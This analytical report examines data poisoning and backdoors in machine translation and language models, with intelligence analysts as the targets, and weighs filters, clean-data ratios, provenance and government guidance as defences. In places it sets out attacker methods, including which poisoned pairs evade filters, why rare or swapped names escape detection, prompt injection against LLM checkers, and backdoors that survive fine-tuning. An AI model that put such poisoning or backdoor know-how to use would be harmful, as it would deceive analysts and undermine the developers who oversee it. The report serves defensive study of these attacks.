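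Rest of World reported that Bing's translation service in China returned no translation at all if the text mentioned President Xi. Tencent's service did the same for 15 ways of writing Xi's name, including nicknames and reversed spellings. The researchers documented omissions rather than softened wording, and nobody seems to have published a retest since.

Such an omission may look the same to the reader as one caused by an attack, but it comes from the operator's own software, which compares the text with a list of forbidden terms, before or after translation, and removes the matches. The translation model itself can be sound, and the operator can end the omissions by removing the terms from the list. When an outsider poisons the model, the error is in the model's parameters and the operator does not know about it.

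A strange trigger does not prove that an outsider planted it. Some of Youdao's rules were meaningless character sequences that no person would have written, which the researchers took as a sign that Youdao also used an automatic classifier. Without that context, a nonsense string that makes text disappear would look much like a backdoor.

### How to tell an attack from an error

Outsiders can learn a lot by changing one part of a sentence at a time. The experiments and public cases suggest these differences:

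| Check | Ordinary error | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same wording with other names | Other names often go wrong too | Other names usually come out correctly |
| Use the same name or phrase in new sentences | The error may come and go | The same wrong wording keeps returning |
| Look for the wrong wording in the training data | No examples, or examples from many unrelated writers | Examples from a few linked sources, often genuine translations with one change |

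The first two checks are only indications, since rare names can go wrong consistently by accident and poisoned systems often translate the trigger correctly. Comparing services isn't conclusive either, because Facebook's error with Xi's name was almost certainly an accident, yet Google's translator did not make it. If the error disappears when somebody retypes the sentence, hidden characters in the original text are the more likely cause.

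Outsiders also have little time for these checks. Google corrected the 2019 and 2021 errors within hours of the complaints, too soon to have retrained a large model from scratch. Correcting one phrase can hide an error without removing its cause, as the remaining mistakes about broken promises suggest. Investigators therefore need to save the exact input, and test variations of it, before the operator responds.

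The training data is the best evidence, and usually only the operator has it. To show intent, an investigator would have to find the examples that caused the error and link them to someone who planted them deliberately. A search for the mistranslated name could still miss concealed poison of the kind Wallace and colleagues made. In the cases described here, neither Google nor Facebook is known to have published the examples behind an error.

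## What could an adversary gain against intelligence users?

No one has publicly confirmed an attack on an intelligence agency's machine translation system, so any estimate of what an adversary could gain has to rely on laboratory results and the little that agencies have disclosed about their systems.

### Which translators do agencies use?

The US military buys machine translation from LILT, a Californian company. In December 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced a contract to extend LILT's platform to hundreds of users in the Army, Navy and Air Force. LILT had adapted the platform to military vocabulary so that it could translate large volumes of foreign technical documents. LILT announced worldwide deployment on 3 February 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *LILT secures contract from CDAO*. The press release quoted in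 DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use* mentions text, video and audio, and lists uses from training materials to "direct action missions" (short offensive operations). LILT says people will use the platform at several levels of classification.

General-purpose assistants reach far more people. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini, according to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). MeriTalk reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the platform by the end of August 2026, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok for controlled unclassified information. All of these assistants can translate, but the Pentagon has not said how many people use them for that.

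The CIA uses AI to sort, transcribe and translate material for its analysts, according to Ewbank (2024), a former senior CIA official. Its OSIRIS platform uses a large language model to summarise open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using the platform, and that most of the agencies' other experiments were secret.

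The best-documented use of machine translation on intercepted messages is by the Israeli military. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, cites an intelligence officer who works with the systems. The officer says the military uses Microsoft's Azure service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages, and can cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. Fortune reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had supplied language translation.

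Other systems work offline. Cyber & Specialist Operations Command's *Project VERITAS* (2025) describes a British app in development that interprets speech on an Android phone. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers partner with Navy to provide expeditionary AI translation tool* describes a comparable prototype that the US Army and Navy are working on.

None of these announcements names the training data, and only those about the general assistants identify the model. It is therefore not publicly known whether any agency translates secret material with an open-weight model, but CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), which summarises a WIRED article, reports that the US military and its contractors see OpenAI's downloadable models as a way to get secure, offline, customisable systems. Recent translation systems with published training data were generally trained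 partly on web text, so those with undisclosed data probably were too.

### Four ways to mislead an analyst

A targeted mistranslation could hide a name from an English search, confuse one person or place with another, reverse or soften a statement, or raise a false alarm. The experiments support some of these effects better than others.

| Effect | Closest experiments | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
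| A name is missing from an English search | Chen and colleagues replaced a surname with an insult, or cut the translation off at the name | They translated out of English and did not test a search |
| One person or place becomes another | Wang and colleagues planted "Tesla" as the translation of "Ford" | They gave no separate success rate and did not test two people's names |
| A statement is reversed or softened | Xu and colleagues turned "help refugees" into "stop refugees" | They tested reversal, but not softening |
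| A harmless text raises an alarm | Sadrizadeh and colleagues made "war" appear in translated news, and Liu and colleagues made speech systems produce hostile phrases | The attackers had full access to the models |

A failed search is the hardest of these to notice, because nobody reads the mistranslation. The insult that Chen and colleagues substituted for a surname would look absurd to anyone who opened the document, but an analyst searching for the surname would not find that document. Many of the other experiments on names would not make a search fail, because they leave the name intact. For example, a search for "Van Gogh" still finds "madman Van Gogh".

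Mistaking one person for another might do the most harm, because it would move documents from one person's file to the other's. But this attack has the weakest experimental support.

The evidence is strongest for attacks that reverse meaning, but an adversary might prefer to soften it. If "will" becomes "may" in a threat, the sentence still makes sense and gives the analyst less reason to look further. Translation tools already make errors of this kind without being attacked. GDELT Project's *AI's Pivot To Fluency & Existential Non-Determinism* argues that newer AI tools lose the measured wording of diplomatic statements by making them read smoothly. It also describes a translation that changed from "grain" to "gas" to "weapons" on repeated runs. An analyst used to such errors may not question a planted one.

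False alarms are more likely to be caught, because analysts are most likely to have alarming sentences checked. They still take up linguists' time, and they are dangerous when people act quickly. The Israeli military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. Even so, one intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues about targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. Their report does not suggest that anyone planted those errors. They also note that Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech, sometimes makes up violent language.

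### A search that loses 38 documents

US intelligence agencies have long wanted to search foreign-language material in English. IARPA (2021), which funds research for them, describes a programme called MATERIAL that aimed to make this possible for languages with little training data, such as Kazakh, Swahili and Pashto.

Suppose an agency has machine-translated 10,000 documents, and 50 of them name a certain official. An English search for the name normally finds 95% of those, and ordinary errors hide the rest:

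50 × 0.95 = 47.5

If an attack alters the name in 80% of the translations that the search would have found, the number still findable is

47.5 × (1 − 0.80) = 9.5

The other 38 documents are still in the collection, but the search no longer returns them. These numbers are invented. A rate of 80% is near the best laboratory results for a single surname, whereas attacks that spread from another language pair mostly managed less than 20%. The result depends heavily on this rate, and on how often the name occurs:

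| Share of translations altered | Found, of 50 documents | Chance of missing a name that occurs in only one document |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5 | 5% |
| 20% | 38 | 24% |
| 50% | 23.75 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 9.5 | 81% |

A search would still find someone named in 50 documents, but it would return only about nine or ten of them, and an analyst might take a central figure for a minor one. The search would probably miss someone named in only one document. If a person were named in five documents and the errors were independent, it would miss all five about 35% of the time (0.81⁵). The errors often wouldn't be independent, because a system will make the same mistake in every copy of the same news report.

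Also searching for the name in the source language finds the documents missing from the English results, since the attack changed only the translations. It may also find some of the two or three documents that the English search would have missed even without the attack. Reading documents at random is a poor substitute, because only one in 200 mentions the official.

Searching in the source language also has limits. The analyst needs to know how the name is spelled and how its endings change. If a document's author has put invisible characters or lookalike letters into the name, a simple search of the original will also fail. A phone call has no source text to search except an automatic transcript, which may contain errors.

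### What would have to go right for the adversary

For a planted error to mislead an agency, several conditions have to hold at once:

- The poison has to reach the system that the analysts use. Outsiders often don't know which one that is, and an agency may use several.
- The agency has to install a version trained after the poison appeared. The new training data also has to include enough of the poison to outweigh correct translations of the name.
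- The name has to matter when the new version comes into use. An official may have lost their post by then, or become so prominent that correct translations are plentiful.
- The analysts have to rely on the translation without checking the original.

If each of the four conditions had an independent 50% chance of being met, all four would be met about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The real chances are unknown. Planting errors for many names would help less than it seems, because the errors would all fail together if the agency used a different system or kept its old one.

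The last condition may be the easiest to meet. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) describes a shrinking supply of military linguists. Its latest British figure is from 2016, when fewer than 500 people in the UK's armed forces had professional working proficiency in a foreign language. Agencies also adopt machine translation to save time. In 2025 a US Army school used LILT to translate an 11-month officer course in a few weeks instead of a year, according to DefenseScoop. That schedule leaves little time to check every sentence.

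Summaries put the reader another step away from the original. If a language model writes a report from translated articles, a mistranslated name can appear in fluent English beside correct facts from other sources. To check the name, the analyst has to find the article it came from before comparing the translation with the original.

### Is a new code name easier?

People who want to keep a name out of an agency's search results can stop using it. IARPA's *DECIPHER* describes a programme that opened in 2026 to help analysts with slang, jargon, coded language and other new or rare terms. Such terms already elude modern search technology, and according to the page, language "can be rapidly adapted to evade detection."

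A new code name works as soon as its users agree on it. It requires almost no resources, and it can defeat human linguists and source-language searches as well as machine translation. Poisoning takes months or years, works only some of the time, and leaves the original text intact for anyone who reads it.

But a code name hides only what its users write. Newspapers and other people's messages will still use the usual name for a minister or a town. A poisoned system would mistranslate the name in all of these texts, including those by people who have never heard of the adversary. This is poisoning's one clear advantage over simpler deception, and it applies mainly to names that the adversary can't persuade others to stop using.

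The case for taking the threat seriously is that a government can easily produce the few thousand altered sentence pairs an attack might need, and can wait years for a result. The same text may enter the training data of several translation systems, so the adversary does not need to know which one an agency will buy.

The wide reach of poisoned web text also makes the attack easier to detect. The poison can affect public translators too, and their users are quick to complain about political errors, so an agency could learn of the attack from a newspaper. The adversary also usually can't query a classified system to check for the error, so it can't safely plan anything that depends on it.

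Poisoning therefore looks practical for a state that doesn't mind where or when it causes confusion, but it is a poor way to deceive a particular agency by a deadline. Adversarial inputs are easier to time because the adversary writes the document and knows when it will appear, but most work reliably only against a model the adversary has been able to study.

### Rare names and suddenly important languages

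Intelligence agencies are often interested in people about whom little has been written, such as a newly promoted commander or the director of an obscure company. These people's names are rare, which makes them the easiest to poison, and analysts are less likely to spot a mistranslation because they don't yet know what the name should look like in English.

When a crisis forces an agency to read a language it had ignored, it has few linguists, no archive of checked translations and little time to test a new system. Its supplier may have to train the system on whatever text is available, and Wang and colleagues point out that few people can verify sentence pairs in such languages. The adversary may even have written some of the text, since government-controlled outlets supply a sizeable share of the web pages in languages such as Uyghur.

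Machine translation systems for such languages tend to make many mistakes, so a careful analyst will trust them less, which gives the defender some protection. The danger probably grows once a system is good enough to rely on but its training data still contains few examples of particular names.

### Poison on an isolated network

Agencies often run AI on networks with no connection to the outside. In *Real-time AI Translation Expands Tactical Intelligence for Defense Agency*, the contractor WWT describes a pilot for an unnamed agency that rejected cloud services because of its security rules. The system translates speech and documents. It can also collect open-source material from approved websites, translate it and answer questions about it. WWT's engineers built the system in three weeks by adapting an existing software framework.

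Isolating the translation model stops the agency's documents and questions from leaking, but it doesn't remove anything the model learned before the agency installed it. An error planted before then needs no further contact with the attacker. Someone triggers it in the ordinary course of work by translating a document that contains the targeted name.

A closed network gives some protection against poisoning, because new poison can't get in until the next update and the adversary can't practise on the system. But it also delays corrections. When Google fixes a phrase in its public translator, an isolated copy of an older model will keep making the error until someone replaces it. Foreign documents still have to enter the network, and they can carry adversarial inputs or injected instructions. Isolation may stop an injected instruction from sending secrets out, but it won't stop the instruction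 from changing the translation.

### What IARPA's TrojAI programme found

US intelligence officials have been concerned about planted errors since at least 2019, when IARPA announced its TrojAI programme to find backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished AI models. IARPA's *TrojAI* explains that developers increasingly use public datasets too large to secure or monitor, and that a backdoor might survive when someone adapts a published model to a new task. It gives the example of a system that has learned to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch is an everyday object that serves as the trigger, as a person's name would in a translator. Joint guidance from several governments on securing AI data also warns of poisoning.

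Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. Research teams wrote programs to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and the US standards institute NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026).

Two detection methods worked best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it became much less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

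Both methods also raised false alarms, because clean models can develop similar weaknesses by accident. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger.

According to Reese and colleagues, no one has found a way to remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model. The methods they tested reduced the risk, but a defender could not be certain that none of the backdoor remained. They consider large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

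The programme found no hidden triggers in use by real attackers. Its teams ran their detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on a widely used system. Other researchers did find downloadable models that contained malicious code, a more conventional attack. Reese and colleagues warn that the absence of known cases does not guarantee safety. The detectors are also imperfect and could have missed some backdoors.

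The programme offers only indirect evidence about translation. Its language tests covered sentiment analysis, name recognition, question answering and general language models, but not translation, speech or models with more than about seven billion parameters. A detector that worked for one kind of task often needed much more development before it was useful for another.

One of its smaller experiments is especially relevant because planted mistranslations often appear only part of the time. In the main test of large language models, every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated those models from clean ones perfectly. The researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. One detector did no better than chance, although others held up well. In an earlier test on smaller question-answering models, detection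 fell only slightly when the backdoors were weaker. The later test had only 12 models, so the size of the problem is uncertain, but a detector's perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't show that it would catch a translator that gets a name wrong half of the time.

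## Which defences protect the training data?

Finding a backdoor in a finished model is slow and uncertain, so developers have good reason to deal with poison before training starts. They can filter out suspicious sentence pairs, add enough correct ones to outweigh the poison, or keep records that let them remove a bad source later. Standard mining filters do little to screen out poisoned pairs, which pass nearly as often as their clean originals.

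### A filter that looks for words that don't belong

In 2022 Wang and colleagues designed a filter specifically for poisoned translations. It relies on two common traits of such pairs: the English contains something that the German doesn't, and the extra words often make the English slightly odd. It has five steps:

1. An alignment program estimates which words in each sentence pair translate each other.
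2. The software uses these links to list short phrases with their translations, such as the German "Albert Einstein" with the English "dopey Albert Einstein". It skips any combination that occurs ten times or fewer.
3. For each remaining combination, it takes a sample of the sentences that contain it and tries small changes to the English. It deletes one word of the phrase, deletes the whole phrase, or substitutes the most common other translation.
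4. A language model, GPT-2, scores how fluent each sentence is before and after the change.
5. If a deletion makes about 90% of the sampled sentences clearly more fluent, or a substitution does so for about 80%, the software removes every sentence pair that contains the phrase and its suspicious translation.

One poisoned English sentence read "He also met dopey Albert Einstein at Princeton University". Deleting "dopey" improves this sentence and nearly every other one where it was inserted, and the filter looks for this pattern.

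The researchers tested the filter on small German-to-English and Czech-to-English systems. The success rates below are averages over eight different triggers.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs removed, German | Success before and after filtering, German | Success before and after filtering, Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short insertion ("dopey") | 78.1% | 89.1% → 20.0% | 89.3% → 23.3% |
| Long insertion ("who was a reprobate") | 49.2% | 83.0% → 41.3% | 78.3% → 76.3% |
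| Replaced word | 11.5% | 57.9% → 40.5% | 47.0% → 37.0% |
| Plain back-translation poisoning, short insertion | 69.5% | 34.1% → 5.2% | 38.4% → 12.5% |
| Selective back-translation poisoning | 78.0% | 63.8% → 10.7% | 63.8% → 32.3% |

The filter did well against back-translation poisoning because that attack needs more text. The attacker planted 1,024 sentences, compared with 64 pairs for the ordinary insertions. The filter removed most of the 1,024, leaving too few for the attack to work.

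Results varied widely between attacks. After filtering, short insertions in German succeeded 20% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. The filter probably stopped most of the eight attacks almost completely and missed one or two. For long insertions, Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining successes to the triggers about vaccines and immigrants. Two of the eight triggers could raise the average to at most 25%, so others must also have got through.

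Most of the pairs that the filter deleted were clean, so a deletion is weak evidence of an attack. In the German test of replaced words, only about one deleted pair in 18 was poisoned. The wrong deletions hardly matter for general quality, since there were only about 300 in that test and BLEU fell only from 25.6 to 25.5.

The researchers used attacks that weren't designed to get past this filter, and nobody seems to have tested it since on a larger or newer translation system.

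### Why a swapped name gets through

Replacing a word leaves the English fluent, so deleting "stop" from "We must stop immigrants" only makes the sentence less fluent. The filter can also try substituting "help", but the language model is unlikely to score that version as much more fluent.

A swapped surname is even harder to detect because the language model is given only the English side. If the German sentence names Doctor Keller, the mistranslation "The minister met Doctor Kessler" is as fluent as the correct translation. A better language model might catch swaps in famous people's names, since it would give "Einstein" a high probability after "Albert". One of the eight replacement attacks turned "Albert Einstein" into "Albert Elizabeth", but Wang and colleagues don't report that attack's success separately.

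The minimum of ten occurrences also leaves rare names less protected. The filter skips rare combinations to save time and because it needs several sentences to compare. An attacker who targets a name that hardly anyone has written about may need only ten poisoned pairs to match the clean ones, and the filter would never examine them. A developer could lower the minimum for selected names, but this would take more computing and make the comparisons less reliable.

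This method needs a good language model for the target language and accurate word alignment, tools that low-resource languages lack. When translating into English, a good language model is available, but alignment is still a problem. The alignment program learns from the parallel data itself, and it does worse when there is little data or when the two languages build words and sentences very differently. Alignment errors caused some of the failures even in the German tests. Other languages may also have weaker results, as Czech did for long insertions, though the paper doesn't explain the Czech results.

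Another suggestion, from Xu and colleagues, is to search for rare or offensive words near the names of important people and organisations. This should catch "fraud Albert Einstein" using only a word list, but it would not catch a second plausible name.

### Giving less weight to text from strangers

Wang and colleagues proposed a cruder defence against poison in monolingual text in 2021. The developer repeats the human-translated pairs during training so that the back-translated pairs have less influence.

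In their small system, enough repetition partly protected Einstein's name but lowered the BLEU score by more than 2 points. A system trained only on the human-translated pairs scored 18.9, and the systems with back-translation scored about 23, so the defence removed nearly half of the gain from back-translation. The researchers attribute most of the loss to a difference in subject matter, because the human-translated pairs came from talks and the test sentences came from news. A developer whose trusted pairs resemble the texts users will translate might lose less.

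This defence also isn't strong enough, since the selective attack still succeeded 43% of the time in the larger system despite eight repetitions. The researchers mention two more drastic options, stopping back-translation or limiting crawled text. Either would hurt most in low-resource languages, where developers have little else to train on.

### Checking that both sides mean the same

A filter that compares the meaning of both sentences in a translation pair could in principle detect that one contains "help" and the other "stop". Developers now use language models to make such comparisons, though mainly to remove ordinary errors.

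*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a strict filter. A 70-billion-parameter language model compares each machine translation with its source and scores it out of five in several categories. The developers keep only translations with full marks in every category.

*MERIT* (2026) combines language-model scores with simple statistics. For each sentence pair, it compares the two sides' length, number of words, punctuation, proportion of digits and variety of vocabulary. Swapping one surname for another changes almost none of these, and changing 13 to 73 leaves the proportion of digits the same, so any protection against a planted error would have to come from the language-model scores.

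It is unclear how well such models notice a single wrong word. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a 2021 competition asked systems to find critical translation errors, such as a missing negation or a wrong number. The best English-to-German system reached a correlation of 0.55 with the right answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test with deliberately difficult examples, even a strong quality checker failed to notice when negations were removed or words were replaced by their opposites, the kind of error in "stop refugees".

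Those checkers are older than current language models. In the *Classical Chinese to English Translations* tests from 2026, checkers that prompt a large language model to grade a translation reliably detected wrongly translated words, but every checker missed some other kind of error. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), which also uses large language models to find critical errors, argues that people must still oversee the process.

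Developers can also alter names, numbers or negations in some good sentence pairs and train a checker to tell the altered pairs from the intact ones. INVAR-Agri does this for agricultural machinery manuals. The method seems well suited to detecting poisoning, because developers alter the pairs much as an attacker would. It also needs no human ratings, which exist for few languages.

### Good translations that score badly

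A strict checker can throw out good data, especially in languages it handles poorly. Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* by running nine checkers on professional translations between 204 languages and dialects, which makes 41,412 combinations counting each direction separately. The checkers included several language models and Bicleaner AI, the filter used for HPLT. A good checker should give professional translations a score close to 1.

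MetricX had the best average over all directions, at 0.62. Bicleaner AI averaged 0.21, although HPLT's developers, who worked only with language pairs that include English, rejected anything scoring 0.5 or below. Even with the best checker for each direction, the average was below 0.5 in 18.3% of directions. Combining all nine checkers didn't help, because the weak ones worsened the combined result.

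The checkers did much better in languages that their developers say they support. One small language model, Qwen3-4B, shows how much each side matters:

| Languages that the checker officially supports | Average score for professional translations |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.85 |
| Only the language translated into | 0.65 |
| Only the language translated from | 0.41 |

People who translate into English are slightly better off, since every serious checker supports English. But a checker that can process only the English side may be scoring fluency, and a well-made poisoned pair is fluent, so it could still pass.

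Ibrahim and colleagues tested only good translations, so their results show how much good text a filter might discard but not how much bad text it would catch. No published study seems to have tested any of these newer checkers on pairs poisoned to cause a targeted mistranslation.

An imperfect checker could still be useful, as an invented example shows. Take Xu and colleagues' large training set of 29.6 million pairs, with 2,048 poisoned pairs for "immigrant" and 6,356 clean ones. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly rejects 1% of the good ones. It would reject

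0.90 × 2,048 ≈ 1,843 poisoned pairs

0.01 × 29,600,000 ≈ 296,000 good pairs

Fewer than one in a hundred rejected pairs would be poisoned, so nobody could find the attack by reading them. But only about 205 poisoned pairs would remain in the training data, or 3% of the remaining pairs that mention immigrants. In the 2020 experiment, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even when that share was 7%.

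But if an attacker planted 160 poisoned pairs for a name that had no clean pairs, and the same checker removed 90% of them, the remaining 16 could still be enough to make the system mistranslate the name, at least in a small training set.

Running a language model with 70 billion parameters on every pair in a large corpus is also expensive, but a developer could check only the pairs that mention names on a list. The large training set originally had 9,868 clean pairs for "immigrant", or one pair in 3,000, and most people's names would be much rarer.

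### How many clean pairs does a name need?

Xu and colleagues recommend adding verified clean translation pairs for sensitive names before any attack. The attacker then has to add more poisoned pairs to get the same result.

In the large system, 512 poisoned pairs succeeded 0.9% of the time against 6,356 clean ones, and 1,024 succeeded 15.6% of the time. About 12 clean pairs for every poisoned one were therefore enough to keep the attack's success rate below 1%, but about six were not.

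At a ratio of 12 clean pairs to one poisoned pair, protecting a name against 100 poisoned pairs would take about 1,200 clean ones. An agency with 500 sensitive names would need 600,000 clean pairs, which would take 10,000 hours to check at one a minute. The ratio is uncertain because Xu and colleagues also found that the absolute numbers matter, and it may overstate how many clean pairs are needed against small attacks. The defender also has to guess how many poisoned pairs there are.

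A cheaper method might be to put the sensitive name into both sides of already verified sentence pairs. Chen and colleagues made their poison similarly, by substituting the surname Brunson into existing sentences, and the error carried over to real tweets. Correct translations made this way would probably carry over too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

With this method, a person would have to check the name and its forms rather than every whole sentence. That can still be fiddly. Xu and colleagues searched for six German words to find all mentions of immigrants. In a language with many case endings, a single surname may have several forms, each of which needs its own examples.

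The verifier should know both languages and have no connection to the source of the text. Few such people exist for some languages, and an agency may need them for more urgent work. Verification can also involve a political choice, because two governments may use different names for the same town. The developer must then decide which name counts as correct before anyone can call the other a mistranslation.

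Developers have to update the list of protected names as events change. A deputy minister who was little known last year may appear in many intercepted messages this year, and the training data of a system built before the appointment will contain few correct examples of the name. Developers could add the names of candidates for office, newly promoted officers and towns near a possible front line in advance. They will still miss some, and protecting a name after the model has been trained on the attacker's text requires further training.

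Giving the list to a supplier reveals whom the agency is watching. An agency can avoid this by adding the clean pairs itself when it fine-tunes the system. They are also more effective at that stage, because Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning largely removed the protection that clean pairs in the base training data had provided. They advise users to pay special attention to terms that appear in the fine-tuning data, but only rarely.

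### What hashes and signatures prove

Filtering and clean pairs both depend on judging the text. Provenance is useful even if nobody can tell which pairs are bad. RAND's *Data Provenance*, following IBM, defines it as the historical record of data's origins and its path through later processing. For a translation system, a good record would include four things.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
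|---|---|---|
| Source record | Which page or supplier a sentence pair came from, and when | Whether the source was honest |
| Cryptographic hash | That a file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash | Whether the file was already poisoned |
| Digital signature | That the holder of a certain key approved this exact file | Whether that person checked the translations |
| Fixed snapshot | Exactly which data a version of the system learned from | Whether somebody planted text before the copy |

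Because a hash depends on the whole file, changing "Keller" to "Kessler" anywhere in a corpus of millions of sentences produces a completely different code. A signature adds a person or organisation to this. The publisher calculates the hash h and combines it with a private key that only they hold:

s = sign(h, private key)

Anyone can then use the publisher's public key to check that s matches h. If an intruder changes the file on a download server, the check fails. If they change the hash as well, it still fails, because they can't make a new signature without the private key.

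But if the attacker put "Kessler" on a web page before the publisher's software collected it along with millions of others, the publisher will hash and sign a corpus that already contains the wrong name. The signature will be valid, because it only shows that the corpus hasn't changed since it was signed.

Records of where each training pair came from are more useful against this attack. Once somebody notices the mistranslation and traces it to a source, the developer can delete everything from that source and retrain. This removes even concealed poison, which a search for the mistranslated phrase would miss. Tracing the error is harder if none of the source's pairs contain the phrase.

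This is possible only if the developer has kept the old training data, with the source attached to each pair. If the same pair appeared on five sites and the software kept one copy, the record should list all five. For back-translated pairs, the record should list the origin of the human sentence and the version of the system that translated it. An organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model also needs the supplier's records, or at least a supplier willing to search them.

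Deleting a source can leave copies of its text elsewhere in the training data. A developer who blocked known government and news sites would have kept 88% of the documents in which Waight and colleagues found Chinese state news. Developers usually address this by also searching for similar text, but they must then judge again what is poisoned.

### What the 2025 and 2026 guidance recommends

Six government agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on training data on 22 May 2025, according to the NSA. The advice, *AI Data Security* (2025), covers AI in general and doesn't discuss translation separately.

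It recommends keeping data in a signed database where people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. Whoever changes the data should sign the change. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the training and audit everything. For datasets of web addresses, it recommends the kind of hash check that several image datasets already support.

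These measures would make it hard for an insider or intruder to add 32 poisoned pairs to an organisation's fine-tuning data without leaving a trace. This matters because, in the experiments, a small number of poisoned pairs did the most damage when they were in the fine-tuning data.

The guidance expresses much less confidence about text from web crawls, noting that nobody curates these pages and no trusted original exists to compare them with. It mainly suggests relying on agreement between websites, for example by accepting a caption for an image only if the two appear together on many sites. It advises organisations that can't examine crawled data properly to avoid it until better safeguards exist.

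For translation, a developer could accept a new rendering of a name only if several independent sites use it. That would stop an attacker with one blog. However, the Pravda network has about 150 websites that republish the same material, so the developer would have to count site owners rather than sites. Rare names are again difficult because an honest translation of an obscure official's name may appear on only one site.

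Other advice in the document fits targeted mistranslation poorly. It recommends removing statistically unusual data, but in Wang and colleagues' Malay–Javanese experiment, poisoned pairs often looked better than the average genuine pair. It also suggests that an abrupt change in performance points to an attack and a gradual change points to natural changes in the data. But a system that has learned to mistranslate one name may show no measurable change in performance.

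The agencies recommend adding enough good data to outnumber poisoned examples, including artificial variations of existing examples. Xu and colleagues give similar advice on clean pairs. The agencies admit that prescribing exact methods for filtering web data is currently impractical, and call it "a best-effort endeavor".

A related document from Australia followed in March 2026. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes it as an expanded version of an earlier publication, which agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US have endorsed. The new document supplements the 2025 guidance.

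NCSC-NZ's edition of *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* says that hashes and signatures don't cover changes made before publication. It recommends holding outside data on an isolated system and testing it before use. It also recommends choosing models that come with an AI bill of materials, a document that lists components such as the sources of training data.

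The document also warns that a model may mistake part of its data for an instruction. This risk applies to language models that check sentence pairs, because an attacker could put an instruction to give full marks in the text. A developer should test such a checker for prompt injection before using it.

The 2025 joint guidance describes poisoning training data as something malicious actors do, but it doesn't identify an incident. NCSC-NZ's later statement that the guidance confirmed adversaries are already doing this therefore needs some caution. NCSC-NZ also mentions research in which several organisations reported being victims, but it doesn't name them or describe the attacks. Neither statement shows that anyone has poisoned a translation system.

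### What open corpora and models disclose

For many systems, public documentation explains how they were built, but it often lacks the detail needed to trace a bad translation to its source. HPLT's developers name the two archives that supplied their pages, the software for each step and the score below which they rejected a sentence pair. A defender can use this to work out which kinds of poisoned pairs would get through. To remove one attacker's pairs, they would also need the address of every page behind each pair.

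Developers of translation models usually disclose less about their data than publishers of corpora do. Meta's developers list the main types of data for their 2026 system, but they started from Llama 3, and Meta did not release that model's training text. An outsider can download the weights and use a hash to confirm that the file is the one Meta published, but cannot check any of the text the base model learned from.

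The military suppliers described earlier publicly disclose even less, though they may tell their customers more under contract. No recent survey seems to have compared major open corpora and translation models on points such as whether each pair has a recorded source, whether old versions remain available and whether a user can have a source removed.

Some developers track the sources of their training data. Tilde, for example, could block propaganda websites by address. Its other measure was to remove whole topics, which an intelligence agency could hardly do because war and geopolitics are what it most needs to translate.

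## Which defences work after training?

An organisation that buys or downloads a finished translation model usually can't see its training data, so it can't filter out poisoned sentence pairs or trace a bad translation to the examples that caused it. It can still train the model further, search it for backdoors, and check its inputs and outputs. Researchers have tried few of these methods on translation, and hardly any against attacks that change a single name.

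### Does clean fine-tuning remove a planted error?

In 2020 Xu and colleagues took a poisoned system that added "illegal" before "immigrant" and almost eliminated the error by fine-tuning on correct translations, which overwrote the planted one. The attacker had only planted text and had no way to make the error last. The test covered one inserted word, so it doesn't show whether an error that replaces a name would be as easy to remove. Xu and colleagues advise using someone else's base model only if you fully trust the vendor or can add enough clean translation pairs for every sensitive phrase. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would have to add pairs for every name that matters.

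An attacker who trains and publishes a model can prepare for users to fine-tune it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made three small language models refuse to rate a sentence's sentiment when the trigger was present. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task.

| Model | Simple backdoor, success before → after | Persistent backdoor, success before → after |
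|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% → 70% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% → 4% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

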